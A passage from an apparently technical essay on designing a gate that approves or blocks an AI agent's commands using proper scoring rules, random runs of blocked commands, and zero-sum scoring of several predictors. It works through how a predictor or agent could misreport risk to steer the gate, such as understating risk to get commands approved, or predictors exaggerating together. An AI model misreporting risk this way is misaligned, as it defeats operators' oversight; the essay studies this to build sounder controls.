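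If the critic is separate from the actor, it gets its best expected score by reporting honestly, but this arrangement relies on the critic having all the information the actor has about the action. An actor that has spent an hour working in a codebase may have found that a script overwrites a shared file, while a critic that sees only the command has no access to that fact. The operator can pass the actor's explanation to the critic as evidence, but the actor still benefits from approval and may describe the command in whatever way gets it approved. Small errors by the critic also matter more for safety than for its score. An error of 0.03 in its estimate worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0009, but can put a command on the wrong side of the approval threshold if the true probability is within 0.03 of that threshold.

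Lovén and colleagues' proof also assumes that the operator scores the critic on every action, including vetoed ones. A real gate can't do that, so even a critic with no stake in approval needs the right fixed score for blocked actions. Separation removes the incentive that comes from the task, but the critic still has an incentive because it chooses which of its reports get tested.

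## Running some blocked actions at random

The operator can run a small random share, ε, of the commands that the gate would otherwise block, so that the critic no longer controls which reports get tested. With ε = 0.01, about one in a hundred of these commands runs, and their outcomes fill some of the gaps in the log. With the right score, these runs also make an honest report strictly best at every level of risk, including levels above the threshold.

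### Dividing the score by the chance of running

Suppose the gate runs every command with a reported risk below 0.10 and gives every other command a 1% chance of running. When a command runs, the operator divides its Brier score by the chance it had of running, a method called inverse-probability weighting. A command that passes the gate gets its ordinary score, and a blocked command that is run at random gets 100 times its ordinary score. A command that doesn't run scores 0.

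If π is the chance of running that follows from the report, the predictor's expected score is

π × (1/π) × [−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)] + (1 − π) × 0 = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The chance π cancels, so the predictor has the same expected score as a weather forecaster whose forecast doesn't affect the weather. For example, a predictor that estimates a 30% risk for a deletion and reports 0.30 will score 0 in 99% of cases, −9 in 0.7% and −49 in 0.3%, for an average of −0.21. If it reports just under 0.10, the deletion always runs and the average is about −0.25. If it reports 0.60, the average is −0.30.

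With random runs, a command that doesn't run has to score 0. Without them, a score of 0 made the predictor exaggerate, and −0.09 was correct. The heavily weighted scores from random runs already include the penalty for blocked commands on average, so subtracting another 0.09 would count it twice. An honest report of 0.30 would then have an expected score of about −0.30, and the predictor would do better by reporting just under 0.10.

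Chen and colleagues proved the general result in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011). An expert forecasts the outcome of every available action, and the decision maker takes action a with probability d(a). Let s be any strictly proper score, P(a) the expert's forecast for action a, and Q(a, o) the probability the expert really gives to outcome o after action a. The decision maker pays s(P(a), o)/d(a) for the action taken, so the expert expects

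Σ d(a) × Q(a, o) × s(P(a), o)/d(a) = Σ Q(a, o) × s(P(a), o)

where the sums cover all actions and outcomes. The decision has dropped out. The right-hand side is what the expert would expect if the decision maker could try every action and score each forecast separately.

This removes the incentive to steer in Othman and Sandholm's example, where an expert believed that two actions had chances of success of 0.5 and 0.25 and gained by reporting 0.2 for the better one. Suppose the principal takes the action with the higher report 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time, and divides the Brier score for the action taken by the chance of taking it. Reporting 0.2 still makes the principal take the worse action 99% of the time, but it now lowers the expert's expected score by (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09.

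Chen and colleagues (2014) compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will study for those and neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing each mark by that chance, so that a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had graded every question.

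### Why every action needs a chance

The construction can't work if d(a) is zero for some action, and Chen and colleagues prove that no other construction can either. They show that a strictly proper score exists for a decision market if and only if the decision rule has full support, which means that every action has a probability above zero, whatever the reports.

If two experts disagree only about an action that the decision maker never takes, they expect the same score from any given forecast, so honesty can't be strictly best for both. This argument is behind Othman and Sandholm's theorem about deterministic rules, but it also covers rules that randomize among some actions and never take others. For example, an operator who tosses a coin to choose between two ways of repairing a database can't strictly reward honesty about a third way that they never try.

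The predictor forecasts only what happens if a command runs, so the gate must give every command some chance of running, but it doesn't need to have a chance of blocking them all. This is weaker than full support, which requires both. For example, the gate can always run a command whose reported risk is 2%.

With a single expert, whose own report determines the chances, there is a small exception. The requirement that Chen and Kash add to ordinary scoring rules, about actions the decision maker won't take, can hold without full support. Suppose, as a worked example, that a gate runs each command with probability 1 − p and pays 1 + p if the command does no harm, p − 1 if it does harm, and 0 if it doesn't run. The predictor's expected score is

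(1 − p)(1 + p − 2q) = (1 − q)² − (p − q)²

Honesty is strictly best for every belief, even though a command reported as certain to do harm never runs. Such exceptions must be isolated, because Chen and colleagues prove that arbitrarily close to any report that rules out an action, another report gives every action a chance of running. The exception doesn't cover a gate that never runs commands with a reported probability of harm from 0.10 to 1, because those reports form a continuous range.

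Choosing actions at random isn't enough to keep forecasts honest when several experts revise a shared forecast. Chen and Kash give an example in which the principal picks each of two actions in proportion to its reported chance of success, using a score that is strictly proper for one expert. In the market version, each trader earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast. If the current forecast gives the two actions success chances of 0.8 and 0.7, a trader who agrees with it can still profit by changing both numbers to 0.75, and a later trader with the same beliefs has no reason to change them back. Dividing the score by the probability of choosing the action taken prevents this, because a trader's expected payment then doesn't depend on the final decision.

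### Weights, coins and random thresholds

Instead of weighting, the operator can toss a coin that ignores the report. With probability ε, the command runs whatever the predictor reported, and the operator gives the report its ordinary Brier score. Otherwise the gate decides as usual and the report scores 0, even if the command runs and the outcome is known. The expected score is

ε × [−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)]

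This is the ordinary expected score multiplied by a constant, so the honest report is still the best one.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses the same idea to keep an oracle (an AI system that only answers questions) from choosing answers that manipulate its readers. In the paper's "counterfactual oracle", a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened. The reward is I × S, where I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper score. The oracle gets no reward for an answer that people read, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read it.

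They illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure, so a company on course for a profit of 6 that received a published prediction of 6 would make 7.8. The network was trained only on hidden predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published predictions did not, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if no prediction were published.

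A gate's operator must likewise not react to the report when the coin selects a command. Suppose an engineer sees a reported risk of 0.90 and makes a backup before the random run. The predictor then learns how often such commands do harm after a backup, but the gate needs the rate without one. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly warn about asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, since the first could then be predicting a world shaped by the second one's answer. They also point out that a question such as whether a medical treatment will work gets a useful answer only if people try the treatment when the answer is hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that hides the answer only inside the system's planning model. That avoids real trials, but for a gate it would replace the missing outcomes with the model's own guesses.

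The operator can also draw the threshold τ at random after the predictor reports a risk p. It runs the command if p is below τ, and the predictor's reward is τ − h if the command runs and 0 if it doesn't. If the predictor believes the risk is q, its expected reward from a run is τ − q, so it does best when the command runs exactly when q is below τ. An honest report ensures this at every threshold, while a false report leads to the wrong decision whenever τ falls between p and q. Honesty is therefore strictly best as long as every interval of thresholds has some chance of containing τ.

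For example, suppose τ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the predictor reports 0.60 when it believes 0.30. There is a 30% chance that τ falls between the two. When it does, the predictor misses an average payment of 0.15, so the false report lowers its expected payment by 0.045. In practice, an operator would keep τ at 0.10 for 99% of commands and draw it from the whole range for the other 1%. Honesty remains strictly best, because the payment τ − h also gives the right incentive at 0.10.

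The table compares the three designs with ε = 0.01 for a predictor that believes a command has a 30% risk.

| Design | Chance of running if reported as 0.30 | Score if the command runs | Expected cost of reporting 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by the chance of running | 1% | Brier score × 100 | 0.09 |
| Scoring only coin cases | 1% | Brier score | 0.0009 |
| Drawing τ at random for 1% of commands | 0.7% | τ − h | 0.00045 |

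Multiplying the coin design's scores by 100 gives the same expected score as weighting and makes the two designs identical above the threshold. Below the threshold, the coin design's scores are noisier because it uses the outcomes of only one in a hundred commands, while weighting uses the outcome of every command that runs. Doubling the payments in the random-threshold design gives the same loss of 0.0009 as the coin design. The main difference is that the random-threshold design runs riskier commands less often. For example, a command reported at 0.90 has a 0.1% chance of running. The random-threshold design also blocks a few commands with reports below 0.10, when the random threshold falls below the report.

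A penalty of 0.0009 is enough to keep a predictor honest if it cares only about its score. But if an agent also gains from having its commands run, the size of the penalty matters. Suppose it believes a command has a 20% risk and can get it approved by reporting just under 10%. This lowers its expected score by 0.01 under weighting, or by 0.0001 if only coin cases count, so the agent gains by lying if it values approval even slightly more than that. Lovén and colleagues note that random execution can't fix this when the agent itself has a stake in approval. Random execution stops the decision from affecting the expected score, but the agent still gets credit for the finished task. The operator can multiply the score to outweigh that credit, but an agent whose belief is close enough to the threshold will still gain by lying.

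### Large weights and limited budgets

Weighting keeps the incentive at full strength by greatly enlarging the scores for commands that were unlikely to run. Under the Brier score, the worst score for a single command is −1 if the command was certain to run, −100 if it had a 1% chance and −10,000 if it had a 0.01% chance. Chen and colleagues prove that the decision maker's worst-case loss in any strictly proper decision market is unlimited if the chance of some action can get arbitrarily close to zero.

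A limited budget therefore sets a minimum chance for each action. Chen and colleagues calculate it by dividing the largest unweighted payment for the action by the budget. If that payment is $1 and the budget is $500, the action needs a chance of at least 0.2%. The decision maker can then give the remaining probability to the action it prefers. If the minimum chances add up to more than 1, no rule fits the budget.

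Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, turn the weighted score into contracts that people can trade. Suppose a command has a 1% chance of running, and a contract pays $100 if it runs and does harm, and nothing otherwise. A trader who believes the command has a 30% chance of doing harm if it runs values the contract at 0.01 × 0.30 × $100 = 30 cents. Unlike in Hanson's decision markets, the trader gets no refund if the command is blocked. Buyers can't lose more than they paid, so nobody has to collect a $100 debt from a forecaster, but the organizer has to be able to make the large payments.

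The large scores also work only if the predictor cares only about its average score. A person who dislikes risk might understate a 30% risk so that the command runs with an ordinary score, to avoid a 0.3% chance of −49. A developer who limits extreme scores to keep training stable creates the opposite incentive. For example, suppose no command can score below −1 and the predictor believes a risk is 5%. An honest report has an expected score of −0.0475. If the predictor reports 30% instead, the command has a 1% chance of running, so the expected score is at worst −0.01 and the predictor gains by exaggerating.

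### What the random runs cost and reveal

Suppose the gate blocks 10,000 commands with an average risk of 30%, and ε is 0.01. About 100 of them run, and about 30 of those do harm. The operator can estimate the average risk with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or about 0.046, so the estimate will usually be between 21% and 39%. That is precise enough to show that the gate is right to block these commands as a group, but not to check each kind of command separately. If an accident counts as a loss of 1 and a block as a loss of 0.10, running the 100 commands loses about 30, while blocking them would have lost 10. The net loss is about 20 over 10,000 decisions.

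Random runs can also reduce the total loss. Without them, the gate permanently blocked the class of deletions with an estimated risk of 20% and a true risk of 5%, losing 0.05 per proposal. If the estimate is weighted as 4 accidents in 20 past runs, then 40 random runs with 2 accidents lower it to 6 in 60, or 10%. With ε = 0.01, this takes about 4,000 proposals, over which the loss is about 200. Without random runs, the loss reaches 500 after 10,000 proposals and keeps growing.

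Rare disasters are much harder to learn about. Suppose a kind of command does harm once in 10,000 runs. Running a random 1% of a million such blocked commands gives 10,000 runs and about one observed harm, with a 37% chance of observing none. An operator would block commands with such a small risk only if the harm were very severe, so random runs provide the least evidence about the most damaging accidents. The Brier score also gives the predictor little incentive to report such small risks accurately. If it believes the risk is one in 10,000 but reports one in a million, its expected penalty rises by only about 0.00000001 per command, even if every command runs.

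### Random release in payment fraud

Payment companies face nearly the same problem as a gate, because when they block a suspicious charge, they never learn whether it was fraudulent. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat published in 2018, describes how Stripe dealt with this. When Stripe trained a fraud model on payments that an earlier model had filtered, the new model performed much worse than the earlier one. Manapat attributes most of the decline to the filtering rather than to fraudsters adapting.

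Stripe's simplest remedy was to release 5% of the charges that the model would have blocked and to give each one a weight of 20 in training and evaluation. In Manapat's invented example, the model flags 100,000 of a million charges, and the company releases 5,000 of those. If 4,000 of the released charges turn out to be fraudulent, about 80,000 of the flagged charges probably were. The model missed another 10,000 fraudulent charges, so it caught about 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

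The company then made the chance of release depend on the score. It released a larger share of charges close to the blocking threshold, where the model was least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 of those with the highest scores. Manapat compares this to a risk team deliberately letting through $10,000 of fraud a month, most of which should come from the charges it is least sure about. Because the log records each charge's chance of release, analysts can use the same weighted data to test any number of new models and thresholds. A gate's operator could use such a log to find out what would happen if τ rose from 0.10 to 0.20, which isn't possible with a log that has no random runs.

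Stripe had trouble with large weights too. It tracked the model's performance over a moving 90-day window, and the figures jumped whenever a charge with a weight of 10,000 entered or left the window. Fraudsters also retry declined cards, so charges from the same person aren't independent. Manapat's solution is to randomize whole payment sessions, releasing or blocking every attempt in a session together.

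Retries matter even more for a gate on an AI agent. If the agent resubmits a blocked command and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of running, the chance that it runs at least once in 100 attempts is 63%. The operator should therefore make one random draw for the whole task and apply the result to every version of the command.

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the travel company Booking.com, reports that online businesses commonly approve a fixed percentage of transactions as a control group. It describes the cost of deliberately letting fraud through as high. It also warns that correcting for missing outcomes almost always makes predictions more variable, sometimes enough to cancel the benefit of the correction. The outcomes of released transactions can also arrive late, because reports of fraud take days or weeks.

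These fraud systems use random release to fill gaps in the data. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used random selection to keep forecasters honest. They invited social scientists to trade on whether 41 published experiments would replicate, meaning a repeat would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. They promised to repeat the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 chosen at random from the remaining 17. They scaled payments by the inverse of the chance of selection, so the payment for a contract on one of the middle 17 was multiplied by 8.5 if that experiment was chosen.

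The 162 traders made 4,412 trades. Ten of the top 12 experiments replicated, compared with 4 of the bottom 12 and neither of the 2 random ones. The market's average squared error was 0.188, against 0.202 for a survey of forecasters taken beforehand, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study shows that organizers can run the scheme and that its prices contain information, but not that the scaled payments made anyone more honest, since the survey did almost as well without them. The commitment was easy to keep because the worst result of an unnecessary replication is wasted time and money.

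### Whether anyone would keep the promise

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a promise to choose at random can be hard to believe. In their example, a project manager must choose between two software developers. To get honest forecasts about both, the manager has to risk hiring the one expected to be slower, which they call "simply not credible behavior". It is even less credible that a company would run a command that its own predictor gives a 99% chance of wiping the customer database. An employee who could stop the command would probably do so, and most people would want them to.

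Chen and colleagues, and later Wang and Pfeiffer, point out that experts don't need to know the exact decision rule, provided they believe that every action has some chance of being taken and that the score will account for that chance. This makes the scheme easier to run, because the decision maker can set the chances after seeing the reports. But the incentive to report honestly weakens if the predictor stops believing that the operator will choose and score actions this way.

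Even partial doubt that the random runs will happen can distort reports. Suppose the operator promises to run 1% of blocked commands and weight their scores by 100, but the predictor expects someone to cancel half of those runs. It then expects only half the usual penalty for any report above the threshold. If it believes a command has an 8% risk, an honest report has an expected score of −0.074, while a report of 0.10 has an expected score of −0.037. It therefore exaggerates the risk, and the gate blocks a command that should run.

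The operator can prevent this by combining the weights with the fixed score from the gate without random runs. In this worked example, the operator adds 0.09 to the Brier score before dividing by the chance of running:

score = [0.09 − (p − h)²]/π if the command runs
score = 0 if it does not run

If the predictor expects all the promised random runs to happen, this adds 0.09 to the expected score of every report and changes nothing else. If it expects half the random runs to be cancelled, a belief of 8% now gives an expected score of 0.016 for an honest report and 0.008 for a report of 0.10. A belief of 30% gives −0.06 for an honest report and about −0.16 for one just under 0.10, so honesty scores better in both cases. If the predictor expects none of the random runs to happen, the rule has the same effect as giving blocked commands a score of −0.09, so reports still fall on the correct side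 of the threshold.

Consent and liability are separate obstacles. In Manapat's account of card fraud, the shop loses the money when a cardholder disputes a charge. If a payment company releases a flagged charge to improve its model, the shop bears any loss unless the payment company covers it. A customer whose files disappear in a random run would have a stronger complaint, because the log would record that the operator had a warning and ran the command anyway. A budget that covers lost money also can't undo other harms, such as a leak of medical records.

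An operator could limit random runs to its own files and to customers who agree to them. But the results might not apply to everyone else, because customers with valuable data are the most likely to refuse. If the predictor can tell which customers have agreed, it has no strict incentive to report the exact size of a high risk for those who haven't.

### Varying ε with the stakes

The chance of a random run can differ between commands. Suppose losing a branch counts as a loss of 1 and leaking a password as a loss of 100. If both kinds of command are equally likely to do harm, an operator can equalize the expected damage per blocked command by setting ε = 0.01 for branch deletions and ε = 0.0001 for commands that might leak a password. Collecting about 100 random runs of each kind then takes 10,000 blocked deletions and a million blocked commands that might leak a password.

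The operator can also make ε depend on the report, as Stripe did. Tax and colleagues suggest exploring more where the expected loss is lower or the model is less certain. Running a command just above the threshold is almost as good as blocking it, so the expected loss from testing it is small.

If ε depends on the report, the operator has to weight each score by dividing it by the action's chance of running. Suppose the operator leaves the scores unweighted and lowers ε from 0.01 for a report of 0.30 to 0.0001 for a report of 0.90. A predictor that believes the risk is 30% then has an expected score of −0.0021 if it is honest and about −0.00006 if it reports 0.90, because the higher report makes a random run much less likely. The weighting removes this advantage however steeply the chance of running falls, as long as it stays above zero.

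Many operators will want the gate never to run the most dangerous commands, even at random. Suppose it runs 1% of commands with reports from 0.10 up to 0.40 and none with higher reports. The commands that never run then need a fixed score of −0.24, as in the earlier example of testing commands on a disposable copy.

| Reported risk | Chance of running | Score if it runs | Score if it doesn't run | What the score strictly rewards |
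|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.10 | 100% | Brier score | – | the exact belief |
| 0.10 to just under 0.40 | 1% | Brier score × 100 | 0 | the exact belief |
| 0.40 or more | 0% | – | −0.24 | only reporting 0.40 or more |

If the operator rules out random runs for a whole class of commands, such as those that could erase every backup, the untested range for that class starts at the gate's threshold, τ. The score for a block returns to −τ(1 − τ), and the predictor has no strict incentive to be exact in any report above τ. For such commands, the operator would have to observe harm on a disposable copy of the system or score several predictors against one another, which can reward honesty without running the command at all.

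## Scoring several predictors against each other

Adding predictors doesn't automatically remove the need for random runs. In an ordinary decision market, it creates new ways to profit from a false report, because each trader earns money only by improving on the previous trader's forecast. Chen and colleagues show this with a hiring example. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader believes the true chances are 70% and 80%. If the trader only corrects A's forecast, the manager hires B and cancels the bets on A, so the trader earns nothing. But if the trader also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A. Under the Brier score, the trader then expects to gain (0.70 − 0.60)² = 0.01 for improving A's forecast, and loses nothing on the false forecast for B because the manager cancels those bets.

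Othman and Sandholm showed that a trader can also gain by exaggerating a worse action's chance of success. Suppose the trader believes that A has a 78% chance of success and B an 80% chance. Reporting 81% for A leads the manager to choose A, for an expected gain of 0.18² − 0.03² = 0.0315. If the manager always follows the highest forecast, no score makes honesty optimal for every trader. Even the asymmetric score that keeps a single expert honest fails here, because its bonus for success appears in both the old forecast's score and the new one's, and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

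The fixed score of −0.09 for a blocked command cancels in the same way. Suppose several predictors revise a shared estimate in turn. The current estimate for a command is 4%, and the next predictor's own estimate is 12%. If it honestly reports 12%, the gate blocks the command and the predictor gains nothing. If it reports just under 10%, the command runs and its expected gain is about 0.08² − 0.02² = 0.006.

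### Do people manipulate these markets?

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) reports two experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Two urns each held 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black. An automated buyer wanted to draw a black ball but didn't know what the urns contained. The participants did know, and they traded for eight rounds in two markets, one for each urn. To make manipulation as easy as they could, the researchers turned away nearly half the applicants for failing a test on the rules and showed the expected payout in each market on the trading screen. Manipulation paid five times as much as honesty on average.

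In the first experiment, 398 people traded alone against a program that always offered a price. The table shows how often the worse urn ended with the higher price and how often the buyer drew from that urn.

| How the buyer chose an urn | Worse urn had the higher price | Buyer chose the worse urn |
|---|---|---|
| drew from both | 17.4% | – |
| tossed a coin | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| favoured the higher price, with some randomness | 21.5% | 40.2% |
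| always took the higher price | 21.8% | 21.8% |

People manipulated prices, but not much. In rounds where manipulation paid, the combined pricing error in the two markets was about 33 points when the buyer drew from both urns and about 6 points higher under the two price-based rules. In the other rounds, the rules made no detectable difference.

The random element did far more damage than the manipulation it was meant to prevent. But this wasn't a full test of Chen and colleagues' remedy, because the traders apparently received ordinary payments rather than payments divided by the chance of selection. The rule also picks the worse urn 40% of the time, which makes it much more random than a gate with ε = 0.01.

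A second trader makes manipulation risky. In the hiring example, someone else who believes that B has an 80% chance can profit by raising B's forecast again, and the manipulator then loses money on B. In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs under a time limit, and the pricing error was 0.6 points lower when the buyer followed the prices than when the buyer tossed a coin. The standard error was 5.0 points, so the result is also compatible with an increase of 6 points, as large as the one in the first experiment. The data therefore can't establish Teschner and colleagues' conclusion that a second trader eliminates manipulation.

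Teschner and colleagues also mention a real market in political forecasts that awarded prizes based on prices at a monthly deadline. In the first month, traders moved prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to respond, so the organizers switched to a random closing time. Teschner and colleagues admit that they felt tempted to trade honestly in their own trial runs, because investors are used to pushing prices towards what they believe. A model that has learned only from its score may not have that habit.

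### Paying for the difference between two scores

Instead of letting predictors revise one another's forecasts, an operator can ask all of them at once and pay each one for being more accurate than the others. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* calls this zero-sum scoring. Each of n predictors receives its own score minus the average score of the others:

payment to i = s(pᵢ, h) − [sum of s(pⱼ, h) over all other predictors j]/(n − 1)

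Here pᵢ is predictor i's report about the action taken, and s is a symmetric, strictly proper score such as the Brier score. The payments always add up to zero. With two predictors and the Brier score, the first expects

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

The term q(1 − q), which made predictable actions attractive to a single predictor, is gone because it lowers both scores equally.

In a medical example from the published version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. A single predictor's expected Brier score is −0.09 if the hospital gives ordinary care and −0.16 if it gives extra care. The predictor therefore scores best by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. The hospital then withholds the extra care, which would have saved most of these patients, so nobody tests the claim.

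Zero-sum scoring also needs a suitable decision rule. Under the "optimistic" rule, the decision maker believes the most favourable report about each action and takes the action that looks best. Suppose two predictors both claim that patients who get extra care die 95% of the time. If one of them switches to an honest 20%, the hospital believes it and gives the extra care. The honest predictor's expected gain is then (0.95 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.56, and the other predictor's expected loss is the same.

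Theorem 2 states that zero-sum scoring with this rule is quasi-strictly proper for two or more predictors. The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. It concerns equilibria, in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own report.

1. In equilibrium, every predictor expects a payment of exactly zero. An honest predictor never expects less than zero, whichever action the decision maker takes, because no other report has a higher expected score. Nobody therefore settles for a negative payment, and since the payments add up to zero, nobody gets a positive one.
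2. No report makes an action look better than the best action really is. If one did, the decision maker would take an action that somebody had overrated. Another predictor could report honestly about that action without changing the decision, because the decision maker would still go by the overrated report. The honest predictor would expect a positive payment, which contradicts step 1.
3. Nobody underrates the best action. If one predictor did, another could report honestly about it. The decision maker would then take that action, because step 2 means that nothing looks better, and the honest predictor would again expect a positive payment.
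4. All the predictors therefore report honestly about the best action, and the decision maker takes it. Reports about the other actions don't enter the payments, so lying about them brings no gain.

Othman and Sandholm had proved that no symmetric score could do this with a single expert. *Joint Scoring Rules* also proves that, among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones can (Theorem 6 in the preprint and Theorem 5 in the published paper). The published version allows one addition, a payment that depends only on the other predictors' reports. Hudson concludes that an incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident and that developers have to build it in. The theorem doesn't rule out the fixed score of −τ(1 − τ) for blocked commands, because it covers only scores that treat all actions alike, and the fixed score treats running and blocking differently.

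### A gate with two predictors

Suppose two predictors report on each command, and the gate runs the command if either report is below τ = 0.10. Each predictor gets the difference between the two Brier scores if the command runs, and zero if the gate blocks it.

| Shared belief | Reports | Gate | First predictor expects | Second predictor expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.05 | runs | 0 | 0 |
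| 0.05 | 0.30 and 0.05 | runs | −0.0625 | +0.0625 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 and 0.30 | blocks | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.30 | blocks | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 and 0.30 | runs | −0.0441 | +0.0441 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 and 0.09 | runs | 0 | 0 |

If blocks score zero, a single predictor can gain by forcing one. With two predictors, honesty already has an expected score of zero, so forcing a block gains nothing. If both exaggerate the risk, either can gain 0.0625 by reporting honestly. If both understate a 30% risk, either can gain 0.0441 by reporting 0.30, and the command still runs because of the other's report. The operator can also change τ without changing the scoring rule, because a block scores zero at any threshold.

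A second predictor also partly constrains reports on blocked commands. *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that a large enough lie about an untaken action gives the other predictor a reason to get that action taken. Suppose both believe a command has a 30% risk and one reports 0.99. The other can report just under 0.10, so that the command runs, and expect to gain about 0.69² − 0.20² = 0.44. The first predictor avoids this only if its report is within 0.20 of the truth. In general, if the risk is q and the threshold is τ, the safe reports for a blocked command range from τ to 2q − τ. A risk of 11% allows reports from 0.10 to 0.12, and a risk of 30% allows reports from 0.10 to 0.50. At a risk of 55% or more, every report above the threshold is safe. A reviewer who sorts blocked commands by reported risk could therefore trust the order near the threshold more than with a single predictor, but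 not the order at the top of the list.

A cautious operator might block a command if either predictor considers it dangerous, but that rule can preserve false alarms. If both predictors report 0.30 for a command with a 5% risk, neither can get it to run by changing only its own report, so neither gains by being honest. Averaging the reports has the same problem when the threshold is low. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that averaging works for two predictors and a broad class of preferences, but the proof requires each predictor to be able to outweigh the other. With a threshold of 0.10, a predictor can't outweigh a report of 0.30, because the average is still 0.15 even if it reports zero.

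The optimistic rule is risky when predictors make independent mistakes. If each of two predictors has a 10% chance of sincerely putting a dangerous command below the threshold, the gate runs the command 19% of the time. Picking one predictor at random and following its report keeps the figure at 10%, and Hudson proves that this rule is also quasi-strictly proper. Both rules require the operator to ignore one predictor's warning when the two disagree, and that promise may be hard to keep.

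### Randomizing only among acceptable actions

Using two predictors can also make it safer to choose actions at random. Chen and colleagues required every action to have some chance of being taken, however terrible it looked. Theorem 12 of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Theorem 9 in the published version) shows that the decision maker can randomize over only the actions it would accept if it knew the truth. In equilibrium, every predictor reports honestly about every action that might be taken, and each action has the same probability as it would if the decision maker knew the truth.

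The theorem requires the optimistic rule and three further conditions, which most sensible ways of randomizing meet. First, a more favourable report about an action must never rule that action out. Second, a less favourable report about one action must never rule out a different one. Third, if an action has no chance of being chosen, changing a report about it must not affect the other actions' chances unless the change gives that action a chance.

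The gate from the earlier example runs every command with a reported risk below 0.10, a random 1% of those from 0.10 up to 0.40, and none of the rest. It needed weighted scores and a fixed score for blocks when there was one predictor, but with two, the plain difference in Brier scores is enough. The gate goes by the lower report. If both predictors believe a risk is 25% and only one reports 0.90, the command still has a 1% chance of running, and the false report worsens that predictor's expected score by 0.01 × 0.65² ≈ 0.004. If both report 0.90, the command never runs, and either can improve its expected score by 0.004 by switching to 0.25. A command that both expect to wipe the customer database never runs, and the operator doesn't have to promise to run it occasionally.

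### A simulation with eight actions

*Joint Scoring Rules* tests the method in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A neural network with random weights sets the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences chooses among the actions, favouring those with higher expected utility. Hudson trained models to predict the outcomes. The training accounted for how each prediction changed the decision, so an ordinary model had a direct incentive to steer the decision.

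The ordinary model became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took, because it steered the choice towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility levelled off. The problem reinforced itself, because a worse forecast for an action increased the model's gain from steering the decision maker away from that action and weakened the incentive to improve the forecast. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions kept improving and utility continued to rise.

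Hudson implemented zero-sum scoring in two ways. One trained the model against a frozen copy that made identical predictions. The other used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different predictions from one model. A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Training against the identical copy worked about as well as directly removing the incentive to steer, because identical predictions tie whatever action is taken. Training with two different predictions removed the steering faster and more completely than removing the incentive did, and the difference was statistically significant. Hudson suggests that a small disagreement helps because the more accurate prediction then scores higher if the decision maker tries the action they disagree about.

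This environment favors zero-sum scoring more than a gate would. The simulated decision maker had some chance of choosing each of the eight actions, so the scoring strictly rewarded honest predictions about all of them. The results changed little when it could choose only actions with above-median utility, but a gate with a fixed threshold and no random runs would test the predictors on fewer actions.

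### When the predictors know different things

The theorems assume that all the predictors have the same beliefs. If one has more information than another, it can gain by misreporting risks to get actions allowed when it expects to outscore its rival. Suppose the second predictor reports 0.50 for every database command, and the first estimates that one of these commands has a 12% risk. If the first reports 0.12, the command is blocked and the predictor gains nothing. If it reports just under 0.10, the command runs, and its expected gain is 0.38² − 0.02² = 0.144. The first predictor does best by understating the risk of every command it estimates at between 10% and 30%. A rival that always reports 0.50 has a Brier score of −0.25 whatever happens, so the operator has in effect set c at −0.25.

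Hudson looked for a rule that would keep predictors honest even if each had private information, and came to doubt that one exists. One difficulty is that the decision to take an action is evidence about the other predictors' reports. Each predictor therefore has a reason to forecast what would happen *given that* the decision maker takes the action. The same bias affects prices in Hanson's markets.

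Using two copies of one model largely solves this problem, but the copies also share the model's mistakes, so a sincere overestimate still goes uncorrected. More speculatively, a model might reason that its copy will always make the same report it does. Two identical reports always tie, so a model that reasons this way expects a score of zero from any report and has no reason to prefer the honest one.

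Two predictors can't increase their total payment by colluding, since the total is always zero. But they may also have incentives besides the payments. Suppose each loses 1 point for every accident, and both estimate that a command has a 5% risk. If both report 0.10, the gate blocks it. If one switched to an honest 0.05, the command would go through, and that predictor would expect to gain 0.0025 from greater accuracy but lose 0.05 from the possible accident. So both keep exaggerating, even without communicating. If they instead gain when a command is approved, either can get it through by understating its risk, and the stake that makes this worthwhile is the same as for a single predictor that the operator scores on every command.

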